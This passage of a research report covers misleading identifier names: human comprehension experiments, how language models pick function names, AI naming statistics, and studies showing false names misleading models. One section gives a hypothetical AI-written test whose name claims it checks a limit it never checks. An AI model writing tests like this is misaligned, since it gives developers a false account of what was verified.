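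The staged procedure is a bigger problem for the comparison. Staged readers had to study the code before they saw any real names. The experimenter then asked at each new stage whether their understanding had changed, so they could correct a wrong first answer. Since these readers never needed more than the first set of revealed names for `replaceChars`, they seem to have reached the right answer while seeing some of the supposedly harmful names. The experiment is better evidence for reading the code before trusting the names than for replacing the names with letters.

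Hiding the method names was also unrealistic. A developer who saw the name `replaceChars` might have realized that the method works character by character. A small survey in *The Significance of Method Parameters and Local Variables as Beacons for Comprehension* (Avidan, 2016) makes this less likely. Eleven developers from the same population read 36 method headers, with the real method and parameter names but no code or documentation, and explained as many as they wished. Eight of the nine who answered for `replaceChars` described a simple replacement of one string by another. They couldn't check the code, so the survey doesn't show what a careful reader would conclude after reading it.

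Other headers in the survey caused similar trouble:

- `addAll(array1, array2)` accepts any number of arrays in its second position. Five of eight people said that it joins two.
- `nullToEmpty(array)` turns a missing array into an empty one. Five of seven thought that it replaces missing entries inside an array.
- `removeAll(array, indices)` also accepts any number of values in its second position, and everyone understood it. The plural `indices` probably helped.

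All participants in both studies were men. The researchers recruited only men for the main experiment to remove a source of variation, because earlier work suggested that men might cope better with single-letter abbreviations. The results may not apply to women, to other companies or to native speakers of English.

Meaningless names can also make code harder to understand. In *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021) asked 113 people to work out what six short mathematical functions did. One version of each function split a long expression into steps and stored the results under names such as `tmp1` and `tmp2`. For two functions, slightly fewer people succeeded with this version than with the unsplit expression. More people succeeded when the steps had meaningful names than with either of these versions. Single-letter names can even mislead readers: two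 of the staged readers of `indexOfAny` thought that its loop ran through single characters, perhaps because a list of strings was named `b`.

A misleading name is probably worse than a single-letter name when the method is short and the reader is willing to trace it. That was the case in this experiment, and perhaps also in the work by Nguyen and colleagues, where neutral names were associated with better Python scores. In a large program, nobody traces every function, so single-letter names would give readers almost no information, while a set of names that were mostly accurate would still help them navigate the code.

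### Mental effort under linguistic antipatterns

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers' Cognitive Load*, Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues studied how hard people have to work when names and code conflict. They fitted 25 students with a headband that shines near-infrared light into the forehead to detect changes in blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, which demanding tasks affect. An eye tracker recorded which word each student was looking at. Blood oxygen responds about six seconds late, so the researchers offset the two recordings by that amount to align them.

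The students looked for a one-line bug in Java methods of 30 to 40 lines. The researchers prepared a clean version of each method, one with linguistic antipatterns, one with poor formatting and structure, and one with both. To add antipatterns to `firstIndexOfAny`, for example, they renamed it `setFirstIndexOfAny` and gave an array called `searchStrings` the singular name `potentialString`. They also edited the comment above the method, changing "first index" to "last index" and describing a condition that the code didn't contain.

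| Version | Bugs found | Average time | Mental effort compared with clean code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13 of 17 | 3 min 21 s | – |
| Antipatterns | 13 of 20 | 5 min 13 s | Significantly higher (p = 0.005) |
| Poor structure | 11 of 20 | 4 min 3 s | No significant difference |
| Both | 8 of 18 | 4 min 57 s | No significant difference |

Effort rose most while students were looking at the altered names and comments, but it was also higher over the rest of the method. The published effect size is doubtful. It would mean that almost every reading of the antipattern version took more effort than almost every reading of the clean one, and so large a difference across 32 readings should have produced a p-value far below 0.005.

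The students took over 50% longer with antipatterns, and their success rate was 65% instead of 76%. Fakhoury and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and the gap in success rates could easily be due to chance.

These results don't isolate the effect of names, either, because the researchers also altered comments, which may have caused much of the trouble. Six students pointed out the condition that existed only in a comment, and all six said they had spent time searching the code for it. Five pointed out a comment that contradicted the code. Only three complained about a plural name for a single value, and one of them hadn't noticed it until the researchers pointed it out. That student then realized that the name had caused confusion all along.

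That last case shows a limit of measuring effort. A reader who notices a conflict works harder to resolve it, but a reader who is fully deceived may feel no extra strain. This fits the results for the version with both kinds of problem, where students did worst but average effort was no higher than in clean code. The four students who showed less effort on it than on clean code all failed to find the bug. Students who thought they had found a bug also tended to rate the task as easier, even if they were wrong.

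Eye tracking gave a weaker result. Students looked significantly longer at names in the antipattern version of only one of the three methods. Looking time, blood oxygen and the students' difficulty ratings were only weakly related overall, so none of them can replace the others.

*The effect of poor source code lexicon and readability on developers' cognitive load* (2018) had earlier reported the same increase in effort under antipatterns, but its 15 participants are among the 25 in the later study, so it isn't an independent replication. The closest follow-up is a separate brain-imaging study in which 28 people went through the whole debugging process, including editing, compiling and checking the output. The researchers varied how they constructed identifiers, not whether the names were accurate. This affected mental effort but made no significant difference to time or correctness. The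 result still raises the possibility that running the code helps people correct some of the mistakes that a name encourages.

Evidence from real projects suggests that misleading names do some harm. Fakhoury and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Aghajani and colleagues of about 1,600 releases of Java libraries and 14,000 projects that used them. Linguistic antipatterns in a library were associated with a 29% higher likelihood of introducing bugs, but the researchers couldn't find an explanation when they examined cases by hand. The correlation can't rule out the possibility that careless teams might produce both bad names and bugs.

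### Misleading names as a flaw in experiments

Misleading names can also spoil research on other questions. If a researcher compares two ways of writing a loop and one version happens to contain a misleading variable name, people will make more mistakes with that version, and the researcher may blame the loop. Feitelson calls unintentionally misleading code perhaps the biggest problem with the code used in such experiments, and considers names a major source of it. Researchers can't reliably catch these names by reading the code. Avidan and Feitelson picked their six methods with some care and still didn't realize how bad some of the names were until the experiment was under way.

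Mechanically abbreviating names can accidentally make them misleading. Feitelson describes an experiment that shortened names to their first three consonants, which turned `start` into `str`. Programmers normally read `str` as "string", but here it was an array of integers. The array that the code appended to it was called `end`, which sounds more like the finished result. A study of this kind may find that abbreviations are harmful when the harm actually comes from a few abbreviations that already mean something else.

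Removing meaning from names also takes care. Random strings and unrelated words such as `superman` distract people. Scrambling the letters of long names produces long non-words that are hard to tell apart. The first letter of the original name can still give the meaning away. Feitelson recommends consecutive letters of the alphabet, or names that indicate only a technical role, such as `num1` and `num2` for the base and exponent in a function that calculates powers.

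## How language models choose names and where the names go wrong

A language model usually writes a function's name before its body, so the name is a prediction of what the code will do. The code can turn out differently. Researchers have measured the length and style of model-chosen names in some detail, but they have very little evidence on how often those names misdescribe the code.

### How a model produces a name

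Language models write one token at a time. A model's tokens are common pieces of text, so it might write `get_expired_sessions` in three steps, as `get`, `_expired` and `_sessions`. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on all the text so far, and the software running the model usually picks one of the likelier ones. The probability of the whole name is the product of the steps:

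P(name) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ after t₁) × P(t₃ after t₁ and t₂)

Suppose a developer asks for "a function that gets the expired sessions". With made-up numbers, the model might give `get` a 60% chance of coming first, `_expired` an 80% chance after that, and `_sessions` a 90% chance after both, so the full name `get_expired_sessions` has a 43% chance. If `remove` has a 2% chance of coming first, no name that starts with `remove` can have more than a 2% chance, however well it would fit the finished code. Function names often start with a verb, so the first token may already determine the action the name describes.

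These probabilities depend partly on the wording of the request. In *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the docstrings (descriptions that programmers write next to their code) of about 600,000 human-written functions and asked it to implement them. Given a docstring that began "Finds the admin port", ChatGPT named the function `findAdminPort`. Given another with the phrase "rotate a coordinate", it wrote `rotate_coordinate`, where the human author had written `rotate`. Feitelson and colleagues found that people also borrow words from descriptions.

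The surrounding code also affects which names a model chooses. If a file already contains `get_active_sessions` and `get_user_sessions`, another name starting with `get` becomes more likely. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025) changed the names in example programs that a model saw before writing its own code. Whether those names were meaningful had a large effect on how often the new code was correct, while their length and formatting mattered less. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that names in the context influence what a model writes but doesn't show that the model copies them.

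Language models also choose names based on common usage. `i` appears very often in their training data as a loop counter, as does `get` at the start of function names, so models tend to use them in the same way.

Most programming languages put a function's name and parameters above its body, so a model writes these names before the code they describe. A model that writes `limit` in the first line hasn't yet written the code that would apply the limit. Inside the body, a variable's name also comes before the calculation that produces its value, as in `radian = math.radians(degree)`.

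However, writing the name early can also help. Once a model has written `get_expired_sessions`, it is more likely to write a matching body that reads sessions and returns them. Many models also write a plan before any code, and a coding agent can rename a function after finishing it. These are probably some of the reasons names usually match the code.

Sometimes the model has no choice of name. A developer may supply the function's signature (the line with its name and parameters), or an existing test may call the function by name. The model then only has to write a body that fits. Several of the measurements below come from experiments of this kind, so they provide little evidence about how models choose names.

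### Four routes to a mismatch

There are at least four ways for a model to end up with a name-behavior mismatch. These come from reasoning about how models and coding agents work, and none of the studies below measured how often each one happens. The running example from earlier in the report could have gone wrong in all four ways:

```python
def get_expired_sessions(store, now, limit):
    expired = []
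    for key, session in list(store.items()):
        if now - session.last_seen > 30 * 60:
            expired.append(session)
            del store[key]
    return expired
```

The body can do less than the name promises. Suppose the developer asked for a way to fetch expired sessions in batches. The model writes `limit` in the signature, then writes the most familiar kind of loop, which collects everything that matches. Two more lines at the top of the loop would have made the parameter work:

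```python
        if len(expired) >= limit:
            break
```

Python runs the function happily without them. A test with only three sessions in the store and a limit of 100 would pass too.

The body can also do more than the name describes. If the request mentioned a cleanup job, or if other functions in the file remove whatever they return, the model may well write `del store[key]` even after writing `get` in the function's name. The deletion may be what the developer wanted, in which case only the name is wrong and running the code won't reveal the problem.

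A later edit can change what a function does without changing its name. Suppose the first version of the function only read the store, using the loop `for session in store.values()`. Weeks later, somebody asks a coding agent to stop the store from growing. The agent adds the `del` line, which needs the key, so it changes the loop to `store.items()`. It also wraps the items in `list(...)`, because Python raises an error if a program deletes from a dictionary while looping over it. But Python doesn't check whether a function's name matches its behavior, so no error prompts the agent to replace the word `get`.

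Renaming the function would also mean editing every file that calls it, which an agent may avoid if the request was only about memory.

Names in AI-written code may have more chances to become outdated. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared commits (saved sets of changes) that contained AI-written code with human ones from the same projects. The AI-written code received more edits, from more people, over the following 30 and 90 days, though a small share of the commits accounted for most of this activity. The researchers didn't check whether anyone updated the names, so the link to outdated names is a guess. However, changes to the code were also the most common explanation that human developers gave Arnaoudova and colleagues.

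Finally, a name can repeat the wording of the request when the code does something else. A developer might ask for "expired" sessions, perhaps thinking of an expiry time stored with each one. If the session objects have no such field, the model might use `last_seen` and a 30-minute cutoff instead. That substitute may be sensible, but if the name still contains "expired", it is misleading. A session would count as expired after half an hour of inactivity even if the user had ticked "keep me signed in for a week".

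Some evidence suggests that models fill gaps in a request this way. When Xu, Ni and colleagues read 200 of ChatGPT's responses, they saw it guess at missing details and refer to classes that might not exist. They didn't examine whether function names still fitted after such guesses.

### Parameters that the code never uses

Counts of unused parameters are the closest thing to a large-scale measurement of code that does less than its names imply. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 human-written functions from about 34,000 GitHub repositories, had three AI models each write a version of every function from its docstring, and ran automatic checkers on all the code. The table converts their counts into unused parameters per 100 functions.

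| Author of the code | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 9 | Under 5 | 6 |
| OpenAI model | 12 | Under 4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 39 | 4 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 75 | 11 | 19 |

The OpenAI model was gpt-3.5-turbo for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B for C. A function can have several unused parameters, so the figure of 75 doesn't mean that three quarters of Qwen's Python functions had one.

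Improta and colleagues suggest that models copy parameters from the prompt and then write a body that doesn't need them. The prompts make this likely, because DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen always received the docstring along with the human author's signature, which fixed the parameters. The models had only the docstring to work out what each parameter was for, while the human author already knew and could see the rest of the project.

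The Python results from gpt-3.5-turbo fit this explanation. Improta and colleagues took that code from the dataset by Xu, Ni and colleagues, whose prompt contained the docstring but no signature, so the model could choose its own parameters. It chose fewer than the human programmers did (an average of 1.66 per function, compared with 2.32) and left only slightly more of them unused. But a supplied signature can't fully explain the unused parameters, because gpt-oss-20B also received one in C and still left close to the human number unused.

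Unfinished code may account for part of Qwen's total. The checker also found about 31,000 unnecessary `pass` statements in Qwen's Python code. `pass` is a placeholder that does nothing, so a function with nothing else in its body would leave every parameter unused.

An unused parameter isn't always a naming problem, either. Programmers often have to accept a parameter because a framework will supply it, even if their function doesn't need it. That is presumably one reason the human code has so many unused parameters. The counts are best read as an upper limit on mismatches like `limit`. For DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen, a human had picked the misleading name.

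All these models are well behind the ones that coding agents use in late 2026. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks chosen because earlier models had done badly on them. The checkers found 933 defects in its code and 947 in the human versions, with a similar mix of defect types. The researchers didn't report unused parameters separately for Claude, but the result suggests that the extreme rates above were specific to particular older models.

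### Are AI-chosen names longer?

Improta and colleagues also measured the length of function names. The averages below are in characters.

| Author of the code | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 13.65 | 13.78 | 18.33 |
| OpenAI model | 17.57 | 18.37 | 18.31 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 13.15 | 18.11 | 16.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 13.76 | 13.72 | 18.12 |

On average across the three models, AI names were longer than human ones in Python and Java but slightly shorter in C. Improta and colleagues attribute the C result to the projects themselves, many of which are operating-system code, where long descriptive names are already normal.

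The prompts offer a simpler explanation. In C, every model received the human signature, and the instructions told it to use that signature exactly. Qwen received the signature in all three languages, and its averages never differ from the human ones by more than about 0.2 characters. It was almost certainly copying the names. The only model free to invent function names was gpt-3.5-turbo, in Python and Java, and its names were about 30% longer than the human ones in both. (DeepSeek-Coder's long Java names don't fit this pattern, and the study doesn't explain them.)

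The evidence for longer names in this very large study comes from one model, ChatGPT, which Xu, Ni and colleagues ran in April 2023. The difference in length may also partly reflect how much context was available. A human programmer who writes `rotate` may be adding it to a class called `Coordinate`, where a longer name would be repetitive. ChatGPT saw only a description of a single function, so it had more reason to spell out what the function rotates.

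The difference may also be hard to notice. Xu, Ni and colleagues showed 44 developers functions written by humans and by ChatGPT, with the comments removed, and asked who had written each one. The developers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. One said ChatGPT's variable names were relatively long, and another said they often repeated words from the parameters and the function name.

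Other studies have also found that models write longer names. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked six models to solve programming-contest problems, either from scratch or by revising a human solution. The models tended to write longer function names than people and to avoid single-letter variables. In one example, a model changed `ml` to `max_length` and `mlt` to `current_length`. Contest programmers type quickly and throw the code away, so they probably use shorter names than people do at work, which would exaggerate the gap.

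### Vocabulary and predictability

Improta and colleagues counted the distinct words and symbols in code written by humans and by language models. The models' code averaged 88% of the human count in Python and Java and 85% in C, which the researchers see as a possible sign of repetitive, template-like code.

This doesn't show that models have a poorer vocabulary for names, because the counts cover everything in the code, including text and numbers. More importantly, the human functions were about twice as long, and longer text almost always contains more distinct words. The models reached 85% to 88% of the human total with about half the code, which, if anything, suggests variety.

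A second measurement supports this for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on part of each author's code and tested how well it could guess the next word or symbol in the rest. Guessing was as hard as choosing among 33 equally likely options for human Python code and 38 for gpt-3.5-turbo's, which was the least predictable of the four authors' code. When the researchers replaced all names and fixed values with generic placeholders, the difficulty fell below two options for every author, and the human code became the hardest to predict. They conclude that gpt-3.5-turbo's varied names had made its Python code look less regular than it was.

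In Java, however, gpt-3.5-turbo's code was more predictable than human code even with the names included. DeepSeek-Coder's code was the most predictable in every language. These results suggest that how varied the names are depends on the model and the language, and they don't support a general claim that AI-chosen names are monotonous.

### Names in real projects

A developer has usually worked on the code in a real project, so it may differ from what a model writes in an experiment. In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) compared GitHub repositories created in September 2025, separating those whose commit messages mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek from those with no such message.

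| Measurement | AI tool mentioned | No mention |
|---|---|---|
| Function name length, Python | 15.99 characters | 13.69 characters |
| Function name length, Java | 14.5 characters | 11.8 characters |
| Function name length, Rust | 16.5 characters | 12.7 characters |
| Words per function name, Python | 2.75 | 2.45 |
| Words per parameter name, Python | 1.98 | 1.74 |

In all six languages studied, functions, parameters and variables had longer names on average in the repositories that mentioned an AI tool. Those repositories also followed each language's usual formatting more closely. For example, 80% of their Python function names used underscores between words, compared with 73% in the others.

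These differences may not be due to AI. People who write detailed commit messages may also choose detailed names, which could create a difference between the groups by itself. Repositories can also be mislabeled, since many developers use AI tools without saying so, and a commit message can mention ChatGPT because the project is a chatbot. Mislabeling would tend to hide a real difference between the groups.

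Tamura and Tsugawa also found that naming styles are becoming more alike. They measured how far apart repositories of the same age were on 27 features, such as average name length and the share of one-letter names. The average distance between Python repositories was about 20% smaller for those created in mid-2025 than for those created in early 2023. Xu, Huang and colleagues report a related trend in code that accompanies research papers, where the share of Python function names with underscores rose from 40.7% to 49.8% over the same period. They note that some of the trends they observed began before language models were widely used.

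More uniform formatting makes names easier to scan, but it has no bearing on whether they are accurate. `get_expired_sessions` follows Python's conventions perfectly.

The study by Mao and colleagues is a useful check on the larger differences seen in experiments. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", worked out which function or file each comment referred to, and matched that code with human code of similar size from the same project, written before the project's first known AI-written code. They matched 36,855 pieces of AI-written code smaller than a file, mostly functions, and 7,471 whole files.

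Across dozens of measurements of size and structure, most differences were tiny, even where the large sample made them statistically significant. Unused values and dead code were the main source of security checker warnings in both groups, and made up a larger share of the warnings in the human code (51.0%, compared with 44.6%). That contrasts with the huge numbers of unused parameters in Improta and colleagues' experiment, although the two checkers detect somewhat different things.

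Mao and colleagues suggest that developers review AI-written code and revise it to fit the project. This seems plausible, and the same editing could improve names. But they counted identifiers without judging their wording, so the study can't show that developers corrected misleading ones. It also covers only code that developers chose to label as AI-written.

### What happens when someone asks for a better name

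In *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names*, Larsen, Wong and Peruma (2025) gave four models functions from scientists' Python notebooks. They asked each model to judge each function's name against good software engineering practice and to suggest a correction if necessary. The analysis covers the 496 functions for which all four models gave a valid answer.

| Model | Names left unchanged | Average length of changed names, before and after |
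|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% | 10.9 to 18.0 characters |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 32% | 10.9 to 19.8 characters |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 27% | 11.3 to 20.0 characters |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 7% | 11.7 to 22.6 characters |

Given the same functions, LLaMA replaced 93% of the scientists' names and Gemini replaced 35%. Asking a model to find a fault may prompt it to find one, so LLaMA's high rate reflects the model's behavior more than the quality of the names.

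The new names usually began with a verb. According to the models' own part-of-speech labels, 86% to 98% of the suggested names did, compared with about 55% of the originals. Those percentages are uncertain because the models' labels for the original names matched human experts' labels on only 36% to 61% of the names, and LLaMA's most common mistake was to label a noun as a verb. The preference for verbs is still clear from the examples. `variance` became `calculate_variance`, and "calculate" was the word that every model added most often.

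`variance` was already an accurate name. Adding a verb helps readers tell a function from a variable, but it adds nothing about what the function computes. The models also tended to spell out abbreviations, turning `MSE` into `calculate_mean_squared_error`. This helps newcomers more than statisticians, who read `MSE` just as easily. Gemini left 53 of the 140 names containing an abbreviation unchanged, and the other three models each left eight or fewer.

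Two other kinds of change are more relevant to accuracy. Most of the models replaced "get" with words such as "retrieve" or "extract". In the running example, this would produce `retrieve_expired_sessions`, which still gives no sign of the deletion. DeepSeek-R1 also changed `update` to `train_model`. If the function trains a model, the new name is far more informative, but a later edit could more easily make it false, because some other kind of update added to the function would fit `update` but not `train_model`.

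All four models gave the same answer for 78 of the 496 functions, or 15.7%. In some of these cases all four kept the original name, but LLaMA kept only 35 names in total, so the models independently chose the same new name for at least 43 functions. This is more agreement than Feitelson and colleagues estimated for people, a median chance of 6.9% that two developers would pick the same name, though the models had the advantage of seeing both the code and the existing name. Agreement also doesn't prove that a name is accurate, because models that learned from similar code may share the same habits.

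Larsen and colleagues recommend that a person review the suggestions. Their measurements of length, grammar and agreement describe only the form of the names, so they don't show how many new names matched the code better than the old ones.

### How often do the names misdescribe the code?

The most relevant evidence comes from developers' own complaints. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, gathered problems that developers had blamed on AI-written code. They found them in three places:

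- Of 914 GitHub commits whose messages seemed to describe fixing an AI tool's mistake, 230 turned out to do so.
- In 299 conversations with ChatGPT that developers had shared on GitHub, 453 exchanges were about a mistake in the code.
- Interviews with 20 people who use AI coding tools produced 185 relevant passages.

The researchers sorted the problems into 87 types. One type, "unclear/inconsistent identifiers", accounts for five commits, two conversation exchanges and two interview passages, about 1% of the total. Some of these nine cases may not be mismatches, because a name can be unclear or inconsistent with its neighbors without being false.

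The 1% figure is a share of recorded complaints. Nobody counted how many names were fine, so the figure doesn't show what share of AI-chosen names are bad, or that bad names are rare. There are also good reasons to expect naming faults to be missing from this kind of record.

The commit sample included only messages with a word for fixing, a word for a problem, a phrase that assigned blame and the name of an AI tool close together, such as "Fixed bug introduced by Copilot". A developer who corrects the running example is more likely to write "Rename get_expired_sessions to evict_idle_sessions", which doesn't mention a bug or an AI tool. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses fixes that developers make without comment.

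The conversation sample also tends to miss misleading names, because the researchers kept only conversations in which ChatGPT apologized or conceded a mistake. Developers usually prompt an apology by pasting in an error message or pointing out a wrong result, and a misleading name causes neither. A developer who dislikes a name can also change it in the editor without going back to the chat.

Arnaoudova and colleagues found that developers also tend to leave bad names in place after learning about them. If developers treat AI-written code the same way, they will never fix most of the misleading names they notice.

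The complaints that Tufano and colleagues gathered also show that a wrong name is much easier to spot when it breaks the program. In nearly 70 cases, the model had used a plausible name for a function or attribute that didn't exist in someone else's code, and the program failed as soon as it looked the name up. In one commit, Copilot had called `selectRelevantChunks()` instead of `selectChunks()`. Both functions existed, and the developer at first suspected a different kind of mistake. When a model names a new function, there is no existing name to compare it with, so a misleading name causes no such failure.

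Other complaints, about behavior rather than names, suggest how often mismatches could arise. In about 50 cases, the AI-written code left out something the developer had asked for, and half of the people interviewed had experienced this. If the function was named after the request, its name would describe more than the code does. The study doesn't report the names involved, so we can't tell in how many of these cases the name misled a reader.

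Tests deserve particular attention because their names tell readers what has been checked. Consider a test that an agent might write for the running example, with a helper that fills the store:

```python
def test_limit_is_respected():
    store = make_store(idle_sessions=3)
    result = get_expired_sessions(store, now=NOW, limit=10)
    assert len(result) <= 10
```

The test passes even though the function ignores `limit`, because the store never holds more than three sessions. With `limit=2` and a matching check, it would fail and expose the fault. A developer who sees `test_limit_is_respected` in a list of passing tests has false evidence that the parameter does what its name says. Four of the people Tufano and colleagues interviewed said that AI-written tests miss things they should cover. They were describing what the tests check, and no one has measured how often such tests check less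 than their names imply.

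## What misleading names do to the models that read the code

A coding agent usually starts a new task with no memory of the last one, so it has to reread its own earlier code to find out what that code does. A project may also have one model review another's code. A false name in AI-written code can therefore mislead both the model that next edits the code and the reviewer that should have caught the problem. Experiments show that false names mislead language models, sometimes badly, though most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

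### How a bad name can mislead the next edit

Suppose an agent wrote `get_expired_sessions` from the running example. A month later, a developer asks for the monitoring page from the first section, which counts expired sessions. The agent searches the project for "expired", finds the function and writes:

```python
def count_expired_sessions(store, now):
    return len(get_expired_sessions(store, now, limit=1000))
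```

The page will delete the sessions it counts, and the new function's name sounds even more harmless than the old one's. An agent that later writes a test or a comment will find two consistent names, although both come from the same mistake.

This loop is an inference. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) examines whether coding agents can keep building on their own code over long periods, but no study seems to have followed a bad name from one edit to the next. The agent could break the loop by opening the function and noticing the `del` line. Whether it would notice depends on how much a model relies on a name when it can also see the code, which researchers have tested directly.

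### The same code under four sets of names

Shen and colleagues built Face/Off, a test framework that changes only the names in a piece of code, and used it to compare four conditions. In the table, the example of similar names is invented and the others come from the study.

| Condition | Source of the names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The programmer | `mean_absolute_deviation(numbers)` |
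| Similar | Words close in meaning to the originals | `average_absolute_difference(values)` |
| Anonymous | Numbered placeholders | `func0(para0)` |
| Confusing | An unrelated "donor" function | `even_odd_count(num)` |

All the changes are renamings that preserve the code's behavior, and Face/Off doesn't rename anything defined outside the snippet. For the confusing condition, it matches names by type and order, so the name of the donor's first parameter replaces the name of the original's first parameter. The researchers didn't check that every donor name was false in its new place, so a few may have fitted by accident.

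In the clearest test, a model read a function and chose between two descriptions, one of that function and one of the donor.

| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Confusing names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

GPT-4o-mini did just as well with placeholders as with the original names, so it didn't need the names to work out what these functions did. With confusing names, it chose the donor's description for almost one function in four, which means the false names misled it about code it could otherwise understand. GPT-3.5-turbo's 52% could mean that it was guessing, or that it followed the code half the time and the names the other half.

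Models did worse when they saw a single description and had to say whether it matched the code. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88% with original names to 80% with anonymous ones and 68% with confusing ones, mostly because it rejected the true description. LLaMA3 also accepted a wrong description for 18% of the functions with confusing names, and for none with the original names.

False names also make code harder to find. Shen and colleagues tested models that rank functions by how well they match a written query. The score is 100 times the average of 1/rank, where rank is the right function's position in the results. OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 scored 91 with original names, 72 with anonymous ones and 47 with confusing ones. An agent that relies on this kind of search could miss a badly named function and write a duplicate.

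### Finishing half-written code

Code completion is closer to what a coding agent does. Shen and colleagues took problems from HumanEval, a public set of short Python exercises, and gave each model the function's first line and the beginning of its body, but not the problem description. The percentages show how often the finished function passed its tests.

| Model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Confusing |
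|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 62.2% | 52.3% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 83.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

Confusing names lowered the models' success rates by 11 to 29 percentage points, which is 17% to 34% of their original rates. All four models also did worse with similar names than with placeholders such as `var0`. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because near-synonyms bring associations of their own, though they didn't test this.

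One of the HumanEval functions calculates the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of some numbers from their mean. It begins like this:

```python
def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers):
    mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

GPT-3.5-turbo finished it correctly by averaging `abs(x - mean)` over the list. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean is 2.5 and the distances are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the answer is 1. With names from a donor function, the same opening led somewhere else:

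```python
def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
    # GPT-3.5-turbo's continuation, in simplified form
    even_count = sum(1 for x in num if x % 2 == 0)
    odd_count = sum(1 for x in num if x % 2 == 1)
    return abs(even_count - odd_count)
```

This version counts two even numbers and two odd ones, and returns 0. The line the model was given divides a sum by a length, which doesn't count even numbers. The model's first new line overwrites that result, so the original line has no effect.

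Many functions start by taking an average, so the opening doesn't determine what this one should do. Yet GPT-3.5-turbo also got the anonymous version right. It may have used the sample call and result listed beside the code in the published example, or it may have memorized the exercise during training. The same sample call appears beside the confusing version, but there the model followed the names instead.

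In another variant, the researchers swapped the names `mean` and `mean_absolute_deviation`. The function was now called `mean`, and its first line stored the mean in `mean_absolute_deviation`. GPT-3.5-turbo returned that variable, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on the variable's name. But because the variable held the mean, a model that interpreted the line correctly and relied on the function's name would have returned it too.

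Earlier models had already struggled with swapped names. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, swapped the names of built-in Python functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, for example, `len` prints text and `print` measures length. The models, which are now several generations old, failed to write correct code after these swaps, and some grew more confident in their wrong answers as they got larger.

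### Which names matter most

Shen and colleagues also changed one name at a time, had a model summarize the code, and scored each summary by how much its wording overlapped with a human-written one. Summaries scored lowest after a function's name was changed, averaging 16.8, compared with 18.5 for a parameter and 19.0 for a local variable. Frequency doesn't explain the function name's larger effect, because it appeared only 1.1 times in a typical snippet, while a parameter's name appeared 3.3 times. In the running example, `get` would probably mislead a model more than `limit`.

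The summary scores are a weak measure of understanding, though. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.8 on normal code and still scored 15.0 after the researchers shuffled every word and symbol into random order, about the same as on intact code with anonymous names. A summary can evidently get most of the available marks by mentioning the right topic.

Names mattered much less when nearby code made the answer plain. The researchers asked three models for the types of 317 variables, such as number or list, that a reader could work out from the surrounding lines. Compared with the original names, names that suggested the wrong type changed accuracy by less than three points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One reason may be that this test changed a single name and left the others accurate, whereas the confusing condition replaced every eligible name.

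### Warnings and retraining

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt to reduce the effect of misleading names on the summarizing task. One included examples of misnamed code with correct answers. The other said that the names might have been altered and told the model to replace them with placeholders before answering. Several scores on misnamed code improved, and scores on normal code barely changed, but scores on misnamed code remained lower with every prompt.

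Retraining involved a trade-off. The researchers trained three small models on code with anonymous names. One of them, CodeT5, improved from 11.7 to 15.0 on summaries of misnamed code but dropped from 22.6 to 20.9 on code with its original names. An even mix of normal and anonymous training code avoided that loss, but the score on misnamed code rose only to 12.3. This trade-off would be expected if names are usually good evidence, because a model that learns to ignore them loses useful information.

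### Predicting what a program will output

A model that predicts a program's output should be able to ignore the names. Le and colleagues tested this on programming-contest solutions and on ClassEval-Obf, a set of renamed programs they released, based on an existing benchmark of Python classes.

The first task was summarization. GPT-4o recognized Minesweeper from the original names in a class that implements the game. When placeholders replaced those names, it described grid updates line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper. Its average score for summarizing whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, as judged by GPT-4o. On the contest solutions, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Names in those solutions are typically about two characters long, so there was little information to remove.

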